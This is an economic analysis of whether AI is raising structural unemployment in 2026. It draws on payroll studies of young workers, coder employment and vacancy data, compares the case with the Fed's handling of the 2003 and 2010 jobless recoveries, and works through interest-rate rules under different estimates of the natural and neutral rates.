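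These figures imply that labor's share of income has been falling. Its percentage change is roughly the growth of labor costs per unit minus the growth of the prices firms charge. If those prices rose by 3.7%, in line with consumer prices, and labor costs per unit rose by 1.8%, labor's share fell by about 1.9%. A share of 55% would have dropped to about 54%. Consumer prices are an imperfect substitute because they include imported goods, but rising profits per unit of output also suggest that labor's share fell. AI could contribute to such a fall, but so could companies' power to raise prices, so the fall by itself isn't evidence of displacement.

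Together, the data suggest that the labor market was close to balance in late 2026, with low layoffs and enough vacancies but slow hiring. Slow wage growth is the best evidence that some slack remained, or that the natural rate was lower than the usual estimates of 4.1% to 4.3%. The best evidence of a structural problem is that unemployed college graduates had trouble finding work. But this hadn't raised national unemployment during the year, so the figures don't match the situation Cook described.

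Low layoffs may also make the labor market look safer than it is. Cheremukhin and Rincker (2026), in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, note that many people took low layoffs as a sign that the earlier rise in unemployment was harmless. But when hiring is slow, any increase in layoffs raises unemployment more. If 30% of unemployed people find work each month, an extra 100,000 layoffs a month eventually adds about 333,000 people to unemployment. If only 25% do, it adds 400,000.

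Services firms were also planning to hire cautiously while their business grew. In *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, Brown (2026) quoted a manager who said in a November survey, "Business is growing, but we're utilizing AI to cover the workload". If many firms did the same, hiring could stay low without a rise in layoffs. This would affect first-time job seekers before it appeared in benefit claims, because most of them haven't worked long enough to qualify.

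## How to test whether AI is the cause

Even if a rise in unemployment looked structural, AI might not be the cause. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies slowed their hiring after expanding during the pandemic. Higher rates, earlier over-hiring and AI could all have reduced demand for programmers at about the same time. To measure AI's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it, and they usually do this by looking at workers whose jobs include few tasks that AI can do.

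### Scoring occupations

Researchers start by estimating how much of each occupation's work AI can do. The Labor Department's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, and one widely used set of scores estimates how many of them a language model could do. The Anthropic Economic Index instead records how often people ask the AI model Claude for help with each task.

Researchers then compare employment in AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do a large share of the tasks, with employment in other occupations before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If programming jobs grew by 2% and nursing jobs by 8%, the estimated effect of AI on programming jobs would be about −6%. This estimate is correct only if both would have grown equally fast without AI. Programmers and nurses differ in many ways, so researchers have to account for as many of those differences as they can.

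The choice of score also matters. Crane and Soto (2026) compared the two kinds in *AI and Coder Employment* and found that they differ notably, although both rank coders among the most exposed workers.

### Young workers on company payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

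The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were very different.

| Occupations of workers aged 22 to 25 | Share of the group's jobs in November 2022 | Change in jobs by June 2026 | Effect on the group's total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

If jobs in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, there would be 110 for every 100 at the start. There were only 89, or 19% fewer. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

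The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, which Money and Banking still quoted a year later. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 19%, because it came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting whole firms, while the 19% is a simple comparison of totals. By the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six.

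The 19% also doesn't measure the share of young people who lost work because of AI, since a gap can appear when people simply choose different occupations. Suppose there are 100 young workers in each group of occupations, and ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed group then has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Something like this may explain part of the real gap, since growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline. But some of the decline remained, and employment grew in every older age group.

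Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. That fits the low layoffs and slow hiring in the national data.

### Other explanations for the gap

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. Without controls, the difference in employment growth was 18 percentage points.

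Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed this result, leaving the gap at 18 points. The most sensitive occupations include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

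Earlier over-hiring explains more of the decline. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, that fall had only reversed the pandemic rise. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

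Still, the decline had started before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, shows that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations had also begun falling before then. Whatever was already reducing demand for these workers may have continued afterward.

Education makes the biggest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. Among a wider set of firms, which they could follow only from 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared for work, these smaller estimates are closer to AI's true effect. But if AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

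A firm that employs many young programmers may also be losing sales for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing workers within the same firm in the same month controls for this. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI still did worse, but this estimate was more precise in some samples than in others. It also changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data.

Two findings point more directly to AI. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mainly use it to help with their own work. The declines were also sharpest in states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. Neither finding proves that AI was the cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and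 colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ in education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that young people whom ADP's mostly large clients didn't hire found similar work elsewhere.

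Even a large effect on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI would barely raise national unemployment. Atkinson and a coauthor at the Dallas Fed calculated that if every job lost by this group had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The actual rate rose by about 0.9 points between January 2023 and January 2026.

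### Occupations and unemployment across the workforce

Studies of all workers have found less evidence of an AI effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab used national survey data to check whether the mix of occupations had changed unusually fast. If programmers fell from 2% to 1.5% of all workers and nurses' share rose by the same amount, the mix would have changed by half a percentage point. They found the mix broadly stable, according to Money and Banking. Later Budget Lab work found it changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the lab found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment.

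These results are more compatible with the payroll data than they seem. If a software company keeps its experienced programmers and stops hiring graduates, the ages of its workers change a lot but its mix of occupations hardly does. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. AI may also change people's tasks within a job before it changes which jobs they have.

Studies of unemployment disagree. In August 2025, researchers at the St. Louis Fed reported "a striking correlation" between how widely an occupation used AI and how much its unemployment had risen since 2022, according to CFO Dive. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reached the same conclusion as the Budget Lab in 2025. They found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and recent changes in unemployment.

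The lack of a relationship doesn't rule out an effect from AI. In an ordinary slowdown, unemployment usually rises more among workers with little AI exposure, such as construction workers, so a similar increase among office workers is somewhat unusual. The statistics also classify unemployed people by their last occupation. Graduates who have never worked don't have one, so these comparisons leave out many of the people whom weaker entry-level hiring would affect most.

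The Fed staff study closest to Cook's argument is *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, July 2026). Ahn and Carollo matched people in the government's household survey to two measures: the AI exposure of their occupation and the share of job advertisements in their field that asked for AI skills. Workers who scored high on both still had lower unemployment than others, but their unemployment rate had risen more since language models arrived. Slower hiring caused the larger rise, since their risk of losing a job had changed about as much as everyone else's.

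For these workers, the number of vacancies per unemployed person has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023, while for workers with low exposure it has largely recovered. A general shortage of demand should have lowered the ratio for both groups. One would expect this pattern if structural unemployment were rising, and Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 points since late 2022. A separate calculation, based on how much more people's chances of finding work now differ, gave an increase of 0.1 to 0.15 points.

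This is the first direct estimate of AI's effect on the natural rate, and it supports the direction of Cook's argument. However, if unemployment rose by 1.5 points, a 0.2-point increase in the natural rate would account for less than a seventh of the rise, and the rest could still be slack. The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on separating lasting changes in hiring from temporary ones, and three years of cautious hiring can look like a lasting change even if it later reverses. Ahn and Carollo saw recent signs that highly exposed workers were finding jobs more quickly again.

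### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US produced a much larger number. If white-collar employment had continued on its 2005 to 2019 growth trend, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are missing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass report concludes that employers never hired most of the missing workers, which matches the payroll data.

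The report compares employment with a projected trend instead of with a group of less exposed workers, so the result depends heavily on the projection. Lowering the projected growth of white-collar employment by a quarter of a percentage point a year after 2019 would reduce the shortfall to about 0.9 million. Slower growth was likely even without AI, because lower immigration and an aging population have slowed the growth of the whole labor force. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

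The estimate also depends on which industries are included. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had previously looked at a different group of industries in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and found employment about 3 million below its earlier path, twice the later estimate.

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline in office jobs. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Few companies could have replaced staff with it that quickly. These industries, which Levanon argues are the main source of the recent growth in national productivity, have kept increasing their output with fewer people. AI could have helped them do so later, even if over-hiring explains the first cuts.

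Job advertisements provide more direct evidence of AI's role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the economy, that share hardly changed.

### Coders and recent graduates

The first of Cook's two pieces of evidence that the transition had begun was that demand for coders had fallen. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board tested this with the household survey. They counted everyone in an occupation where programming is an important skill, then estimated how many of these coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. If an industry shrinks by 5%, for example, they expect its number of coders to fall by 5% too, and attribute only a larger fall to something specific to coding.

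Coder employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, after adjusting for changes in the industries that employ coders. Over three years, that adds up to about 9% fewer coders than there would otherwise have been. "Declined" is therefore too strong for the total number of coders, but it is accurate for young ones, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations including software development.

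Crane and Soto point out that some of the people missing from these occupations may have found good jobs in others. People with other job titles may also be doing more coding, in which case the numbers overstate the loss.

There is also a good argument that AI will eventually increase the number of coders. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, notes that earlier programming tools made software cheaper and better, and people bought so much more of it that the number of developers rose. If AI lets each coder produce 20% more and customers want 30% more software, companies need about 8% more coders. If customers want only 10% more, companies need about 8% fewer. Crane and Soto think strong growth in demand is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products, so the slowdown so far doesn't settle whether AI will eventually raise or lower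 the number of coders.

Cook's other evidence was higher unemployment among recent college graduates. Their unemployment rate was about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with around 4.3% nationally, according to New York Fed figures in JBizNews' *New Grads Face The Tightest Entry-Level Labor Market In Years*. More than 41% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree. Before the pandemic, graduates usually had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole.

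These figures show that graduates are having a hard time, but give little evidence of why. When employers everywhere hire less, people looking for their first job suffer most, with or without AI. AI-exposed jobs often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later and depend on hiring at the ages the payroll study covers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, which makes a general hiring slowdown less convincing as the only explanation.

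### Why the unemployment rate may respond late

If AI begins to displace many more people, the unemployment rate may not show it for years. In a survey described by Money and Banking, Karger and colleagues asked economists for forecasts under three levels of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI remains an assistant. With moderate progress, it becomes a collaborator and can drive as well as a person. With rapid progress, it does years of research in days, outperforms office administrators and can work in any home or factory.

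Despite these differences, the economists expected nearly the same unemployment rate in each case. They expected larger effects on employment and labor force participation, but mostly over decades. People who can't find work in one occupation may take a worse job in another, stay in school longer or stop looking, and none of these adds to unemployment. A low unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence against displacement.

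The forecasts could be wrong, mainly because nobody has seen how a labor market responds to machines that can do most office work. The economists also gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, and they answered before most of the 2026 advances in AI. Those low odds don't affect the comparison, because each forecast assumed a given level of progress.

According to the same survey, the share of working hours in which people use AI should differ much more between the three cases. That share would measure how far AI has spread, but not its effect on jobs. Hiring rates by age and exposure to AI measure that effect more directly, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month.

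### Job losses from AI can still be slack

Even with better data on exposure, the Fed could not tell from such data alone whether to cut interest rates. Comparing exposed workers with others misses anything that affects both groups equally. If AI shifted income from wages to profits and people spent less as a result, both groups might lose jobs at the same rate. The comparison would show no effect, even though AI had caused the job losses and a rate cut could reverse them.

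What displaced workers could do next also matters. Ahn and Carollo cite research by Manning and Aguirre, who found that many workers in highly exposed jobs are relatively well placed to adapt to losing them. These workers could fill other vacancies if employers had more orders, so some of their unemployment would be slack.

Suppose an insurance company replaces 100 customer service representatives with AI. If local clinics and hotels would train these workers in a week and need only more customers to start hiring, a rate cut could help most of them find work. If the only vacancies are for nurses and electricians, as in the earlier example of the programmers, a cut would help much less. An exposure study would count 100 lost jobs in both cases.

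## What happened when earlier unemployment was called structural

Twice since 2000, US output recovered from a recession while unemployment rose or stayed high. Both times, some economists and officials at the Federal Reserve argued that much of the unemployment was structural. Cook's scenario would require the same kind of judgment, and enough years have passed to assess the earlier ones.

### Growth without jobs from 2001 to 2003

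The 2001 recession lasted from March to November. By mid-2003, GDP was 4.5% above its 2001 low, but employers were still cutting jobs, as New York Fed economists Groshen and Potter (2003) noted in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* Payroll employment fell by almost 0.4% in 2002 and another 0.3% in the first seven months of 2003. Output per worker must therefore have grown by more than 5% in under two years, while the average workweek hardly changed. Unemployment rose from 5.5% at the end of the recession to 6.3% in June 2003.

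This is the closest US precedent for growth with rising unemployment. The table uses employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and GDP growth from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| Year | GDP growth | People employed (millions) | Unemployment rate | Labor force participation | Fed's target rate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.1% | 136.9 | 4.0% | 67.1% | 6.50% |
| 2001 | 1.0% | 136.9 | 4.7% | 66.8% | 1.75% |
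| 2002 | 1.7% | 136.5 | 5.8% | 66.6% | 1.25% |
| 2003 | 2.8% | 137.7 | 6.0% | 66.2% | 1.00% |
| 2004 | 3.8% | 139.3 | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.25% |
| 2005 | 3.5% | 141.7 | 5.1% | 66.0% | 4.25% |
| 2006 | 2.8% | 144.4 | 4.6% | 66.2% | 5.25% |
| 2007 | 2.0% | 146.0 | 4.6% | 66.0% | 4.25% |

Some of the increase in employment in 2003 came from new population estimates, so the labor market was weaker that year than it appears in the table.

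Slack alone could explain the rise in unemployment between November 2001 and June 2003. Output grew 4.5% over seven quarters, or about 2.5% a year. If fast productivity growth had raised potential growth to 3.5%, output would have fallen a further 1% behind potential each year. Okun's law would then predict a rise in unemployment of about 0.8 points, which matches the actual rise. But this result depends on the assumed growth of potential output, which nobody knew at the time.

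Groshen and Potter instead blamed structural change. In earlier recessions, many employers had laid people off temporarily and called them back when orders recovered. Temporary layoffs barely rose in 2001, so more of the unemployed had to find jobs at other firms, which takes longer.

Groshen and Potter also compared job growth in seventy industries during the recession and the first year of recovery. They called an industry's change cyclical if it lost jobs in the recession and then regained them, and structural if it kept losing jobs or gained them in both periods. By this method, 79% of employees worked in industries undergoing structural change, compared with about half in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s.

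The 79% figure includes everyone in those industries, even people in growing ones who never lost a job, so it isn't the share of unemployment that was structural. Permanent layoffs aren't always structural either. A cook whose restaurant closes can work at another one when people start eating out again.

The method can also mistake a slow recovery in demand for structural change. Suppose national employment falls by 1% in a recession and by another 0.5% over the next year because demand is still weak. Makers of factory machines, whose customers are quick to postpone orders, cut 6% of their jobs and then another 3%. Groshen and Potter subtracted the average change from each industry's figures. That would leave losses of 5% and 2.5%, so they would call the job losses structural. But if orders returned in the third year and the firms hired again, the unemployment would have been slack. Katharine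 Abraham and Lawrence Katz raised a similar objection to an earlier theory in 1986, arguing that a general fall in demand can look like a shift of jobs between industries because it affects some more than others.

The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) concluded that shifts between broad industries could not adequately explain the weak job growth. Its author, Ellen Rissman, also rejected the structural explanation in 2004, with her colleagues Daniel Aaronson and Daniel Sullivan. Groshen and Potter had acknowledged that the job losses might not last, and that firms might only be adjusting more slowly than usual. They found that employers were creating few jobs but were not cutting unusually many, similar to the low layoffs and slow hiring of 2026.

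### The Fed's response and what followed

The Fed responded as though much of the unemployment was slack. In June 2003 it made its thirteenth rate cut since January 2001, taking the rate to 1%, a 45-year low, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Fed Slashes Rates to Four Decade Lows* (2003). The Federal Reserve's statement that day (2003) described underlying productivity growth as "still robust", so officials knew that firms were producing more per worker. They cut anyway because growth was disappointing and inflation was low. Excluding food and energy, PCE prices were rising by only about 1.5% a year, and the FOMC had said in May that it was more worried about a large fall in inflation than a rise. Minutes from the Federal Reserve's June meeting show that members also discussed other ways to stimulate the economy in case they ran out of room to cut.

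Unemployment peaked that month and fell to an average of 4.6% in 2006. The Fed began raising rates in June 2004 and had raised them to 5.25% two years later. Inflation excluding food and energy rose to a little over 2%, which suggests that most of the slack had gone by then. Most of the unemployment in 2003 therefore wasn't permanent.

The structural explanation was partly right, though. Some people left the labor force instead of finding jobs. The share of adults with a job fell from 64.4% in 2000 to 62.3% in 2003 and had recovered only to 63.0% by 2007. Aging explains some of this decline. Groshen and Potter also found that teenagers, many of whom were staying in school longer, made up about half of the early decline in labor force participation.

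The housing boom may also have hidden a lasting loss of factory work. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo argued in 2012 that construction had employed people who would otherwise have been out of work as manufacturing declined. Low interest rates encouraged home building, so the Fed could reduce unemployment without solving the underlying problem. When the boom ended, many of those construction jobs disappeared.

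### Kocherlakota's argument after the financial crisis

Unemployment rose from 4.4% in the spring of 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009, and was still 9.5% in July 2010. In a speech in Michigan the next month, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, made an argument close to Cook's.

In *Inside the FOMC*, Kocherlakota (2010) noted that the vacancy rate had risen by about 20% in a year without reducing unemployment. He estimated that unemployment would have been about 6.5% if the relationship between vacancies and unemployment from 2000 to mid-2008 had still held. He attributed the additional three percentage points to a mismatch between workers and vacancies, and said that the Fed "does not have a means to transform construction workers into manufacturing workers".

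Three percentage points was two-thirds of the rise in unemployment since December 2007, when the rate was 5.0%, but less than a third of all unemployment. The comparison therefore didn't support Kocherlakota's conclusion that most of the existing unemployment was due to mismatch. He also relied on an outward shift of the Beveridge curve, which can happen early in a recovery even if matching hasn't worsened.

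He forecast that unemployment would stay above 8% into 2012, and it did. But weak demand would also have made unemployment fall slowly, so the accurate forecast didn't show that he was right about the cause. His inflation forecast was a better test. Inflation was about 1% when he spoke, and he later wrote that he had expected a rapid fall in unemployment to push it too high.

### Testing the mismatch explanation

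In *The United States Labor Market*, Lazear and Spletzer (2012) tested Kocherlakota's explanation by comparing unemployment with vacancies in each industry. Suppose construction has 80 unemployed workers and 20 vacancies, and health care has 40 of each. Together they have two unemployed people per vacancy. To give each industry that same ratio, 40 of the 120 unemployed, or 33%, would have to move from construction to health care. That share is the mismatch index, and it wouldn't change if a recession doubled unemployment in both industries.

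The mismatch index rose from about 19% in December 2007 to 29% in June 2009. By late 2011 it had fallen back to its earlier level, although unemployment was still almost twice as high as in 2007. Lazear and Spletzer concluded that the increase in mismatch had been temporary.

Retraining wouldn't have helped most of the unemployed find work quickly, because unemployed people outnumbered vacancies in every industry. Even education and health services had about twice as many unemployed people as vacancies in 2011. Unemployed builders who retrained as nurses or teachers would have joined other people already looking for those jobs. The programmers in the earlier example, by contrast, were in a city with plenty of nursing vacancies.

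Construction suffered more than other industries. It had about 8% of the workforce but accounted for 19% of the rise in unemployment. It also accounted for about 22% of the initial decline in unemployment from October 2009. Some of those workers found jobs in other industries, so the decline doesn't mean all the building jobs came back.

Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, estimated how much lower unemployment would have been if people had looked for work where they were most likely to find it. Unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. Mismatch across industries explained about 0.75 points of this rise, while mismatch across detailed occupations explained about 1.6 points, or 30%.

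They called their mismatch estimates an upper bound because they assumed that unemployed people could change industry or occupation at no cost. Mismatch could also lead firms to advertise jobs in the wrong places, which might add as much as half a percentage point. Still, mismatch had declined steadily through 2010. Kocherlakota had attributed three points to mismatch, almost twice their main estimate for occupations.

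Another explanation was that extended unemployment benefits and other expanded government aid had given workers less reason to take jobs. The economist Casey Mulligan argued that this accounted for most of the fall in hours worked. But if people had become less willing to work, employers should have had to offer higher wages. Jesse Rothstein found that wages had fallen instead, which fits weak demand better.

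### Kocherlakota's change of mind

Kocherlakota was slow to change his view. He voted against easier policy in August and September 2011, according to Salon. Treasury & Risk's *Fed's Kocherlakota Backs More Accommodation* (2012) reported that in April 2012 he still thought the Fed might have to raise rates that year or the next.

By September he wanted the Fed to keep rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5%, as long as it expected inflation of no more than 2.25% in two years' time. Kocherlakota (2012), in *Planning for Liftoff*, justified these numbers with a simple formula:

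expected inflation = 2% − a × (unemployment rate − natural rate)

Here *a* measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment, and he thought it was less than 0.5. Most FOMC members estimated the long-run unemployment rate at between 5.2% and 6%. If the natural rate was 6%, letting unemployment fall to 5.5% would raise expected inflation to no more than 2.25%.

The inflation limit also protected the Fed against a mistake about the natural rate. If the true natural rate had been 8% and *a* had been 0.5, expected inflation would have reached 2.25% when unemployment was still 7.5%. The Fed could then have considered raising interest rates without waiting for unemployment to fall to 5.5%.

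In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, Kocherlakota (2016) wrote that inflation started to weaken in 2011, fell below 2% in early 2012 and stayed there. He also cited research, including Lazear's presentation to the Kansas City Fed's 2012 Jackson Hole conference, that suggested he had been largely wrong about mismatch. He thought his mistake had done little harm because other FOMC members had better forecasts.

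But Kocherlakota argued that the FOMC as a whole had still done too little. In late 2010, its median member considered it appropriate for unemployment to be about 7% three years later, with inflation of only 1.5%. By his account, the committee's caution didn't come from a fear of inflation, so a mistaken belief in structural unemployment can't explain all of the slow response.

Unemployment eventually fell much further than even his revised plan required. It averaged 6.2% in 2014, 4.9% in 2016 and 3.7% in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). PCE inflation averaged about 2% in 2018 and about 1.5% in 2019. If three percentage points of 2010's unemployment had been permanently structural, inflation should have risen long before unemployment fell below 4%.

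Long spells without work also seem to have done less lasting damage than many economists feared. In June 2012, 42% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, compared with a pre-recession high of 26% in 1983. Some of these people may have left the labor force for good, but unemployment still fell to its lowest level in decades.

The later fall in unemployment can't show exactly how much was slack in 2010. Nine years is long enough for many people to retrain or move, so some structural unemployment could have disappeared too. The low inflation and the early decline in mismatch are stronger evidence that most of it was slack.

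Unemployment after a crisis can become structural. Kocherlakota noted in 2012 that Swedish policymakers had correctly concluded that their country's crisis in the early 1990s had permanently damaged its labor market. When US unemployment reached 10.8% in the early 1980s, some economists thought the natural rate had risen, but unemployment later fell below 6%. Either outcome would have been hard to predict from the peak unemployment rate.

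### Displacement during an expansion

These episodes are a reason to be skeptical when someone calls a rise in unemployment structural. But both began with a recession, so weak demand was a likely cause. If AI displaced people while the economy was growing steadily, there might be no fall in spending to explain the unemployment. Demand could still lag behind potential output, as it may have in 2002, but strong growth and plentiful vacancies would make that less likely.

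In 2009 there were about five unemployed people for every vacancy, while in October 2026 there were slightly more vacancies than unemployed people. If vacancies stayed that plentiful while unemployment rose, Lazear and Spletzer's argument about nurses and teachers would no longer apply, because displaced workers who retrained could find openings. Mismatch might then explain much more of the unemployment than it did after 2008. If vacancies instead fell in most industries, the labor market would look more like it did in 2010.

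Comparing industries could miss much of the mismatch that AI causes. Banks, hospitals and software companies all employ programmers, so programmers could lose work without any one industry shrinking much. Şahin and colleagues found about twice as much mismatch between detailed occupations as between industries, and occupational mismatch contributed most to unemployment among college graduates. In some recent data, college graduates' job prospects have also weakened the most.

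Lazear and Spletzer also doubted the structural explanation because unemployment had risen by more than five points in a little over two years, and industries rarely change that fast. AI might change occupations faster because companies can give the same software to many offices at once. Even so, slow hiring of young programmers is very different from a sudden rise in unemployment among builders, shop staff and office workers.

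Mistaking structural unemployment for slack would do more harm in 2026 than in 2003 or 2010 because inflation is higher. Suppose the Fed made this mistake and pushed unemployment one percentage point below the natural rate. By Kocherlakota's formula, that could raise inflation by as much as half a point. In 2010, inflation could have risen from about 1% to 1.5%, closer to the Fed's 2% target. From the July 2026 PCE rate of 3.7%, it could rise to about 4.2%, more than twice the target.

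High inflation would also be harder to interpret. In 2003 and 2010, low inflation was a sign of slack. But if energy prices or demand for AI equipment are pushing inflation up, it can stay above 2% even when many displaced workers could fill jobs in other industries. The Fed would have to check whether wages were rising quickly in the occupations with vacancies, and whether inflation slowed once energy and equipment prices stopped rising.

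AI investment could also hide displacement for a while, as home building may have hidden the loss of factory jobs before 2007. If data center construction slowed after AI had replaced some office jobs, unemployment could rise because of both weaker demand and earlier displacement. A rate cut might help restore construction work but might not bring back the office jobs.

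## How to set interest rates when the natural rate may have moved

A policymaker who has studied the vacancy, wage and inflation data still has to choose an interest rate. Economists often start from a policy rule, a formula for calculating the interest rate from inflation, unemployment and estimates of the natural rate of unemployment (u\*) and the neutral interest rate (r\*). The FOMC regularly consults several rules but doesn't strictly follow any. Working through these rules shows how much the right rate depends on estimates of u\* and r\*, which nobody can check directly.

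### From an estimate to a rate

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which went to Congress in July, lists the balanced-approach rule:

interest rate = r\* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (u\* − unemployment rate)

(The FOMC also uses the phrase "balanced approach" for its general strategy when its goals conflict, but that strategy isn't a formula.) Inflation here means core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices and is usually the better guide to where overall inflation is heading.

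The first two terms add up to the rate that would be neutral at current inflation. The third adds half a point for each point of inflation above the 2% target. Together, these three terms raise the rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after subtracting inflation. The last term lowers the rate by two points for each point of unemployment above the natural rate.

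Suppose inflation is 3%, r\* is 1%, and unemployment has risen from 4.3% to 5.3%. If the natural rate of unemployment is still 4.3%, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 2.5%. If it has also risen to 5.3%, the last term is zero and the rule gives 4.5%. Starting from an interest rate of 4%, a policymaker who thinks the natural rate is unchanged would cut by 1.5 points, while one who thinks it has risen would raise by half a point.

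Smaller disagreements about the natural rate also affect the rule's interest rate. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 points since late 2022, which would raise the rule's rate by 0.4 points. The estimates Kugler compared for the end of 2024 ranged from 4.1% to about 5%, a gap that would change the rule's rate by about 1.8 points.

The Taylor rule, which the Fed's report also lists, responds half as strongly to unemployment. In the same example it gives 3.5% or 4.5%. A weaker response makes a wrong estimate of u\* less harmful, but it also helps the unemployed less when the slack is real.

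### AI and the neutral rate

When r\* changes, the rate the rule prescribes changes by the same amount. Broaddus argued in the 1990s that faster productivity growth raises r\* because people who expect to be richer spend more now. Jefferson (2026), the Fed's vice chair, gave a second reason in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*: firms also want to invest more because new equipment earns more.

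Cook thought AI investment might already have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, since companies were investing heavily even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past twenty years. She thought the neutral rate could fall again once most of the productivity gains had arrived, because firms might by then have built most of the data centers they needed and the economy could meet more of the demand. She also raised the possibility that income would shift toward well-off people, which would lower the rate too.

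The table shows the balanced-approach rate for different estimates, with inflation at 3% and unemployment at 5.3% throughout.

| | r\* = 0.5% | r\* = 1.0% | r\* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| u\* = 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| u\* = 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| u\* = 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

If AI raised both r\* and u\*, as Cook thought possible, the Fed might need to set its rate at 5% during the investment boom. It could then cut the rate to 4% as r\* fell, even if none of the displaced workers had found jobs.

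These values of r\* are close to the ones policymakers use. In March 2026 Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson gave a possible long-run level of the federal funds rate for each of three paths of productivity growth. The rate might be 2.5% if productivity growth fell back to between 1% and 1.5% a year, 3.1% if growth were about 2.25%, and 3.5% if growth were noticeably faster. Subtracting 2% inflation gives an r\* of 0.5%, 1.1% or 1.5%. Barr had already raised his long-run estimate modestly because of higher productivity.

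The Fed's published calculations take r\* from a survey that asks market participants about the long run. A three-year construction boom might barely change their answers, though it would raise the rate needed today. So a policymaker who accepts Cook's argument has to use judgment to add the temporary increase. The survey may also make r\* look more certain than it is. Paulson found that the spread of views within the FOMC had doubled since before the pandemic, while the spread among private forecasters had stayed the same or narrowed.

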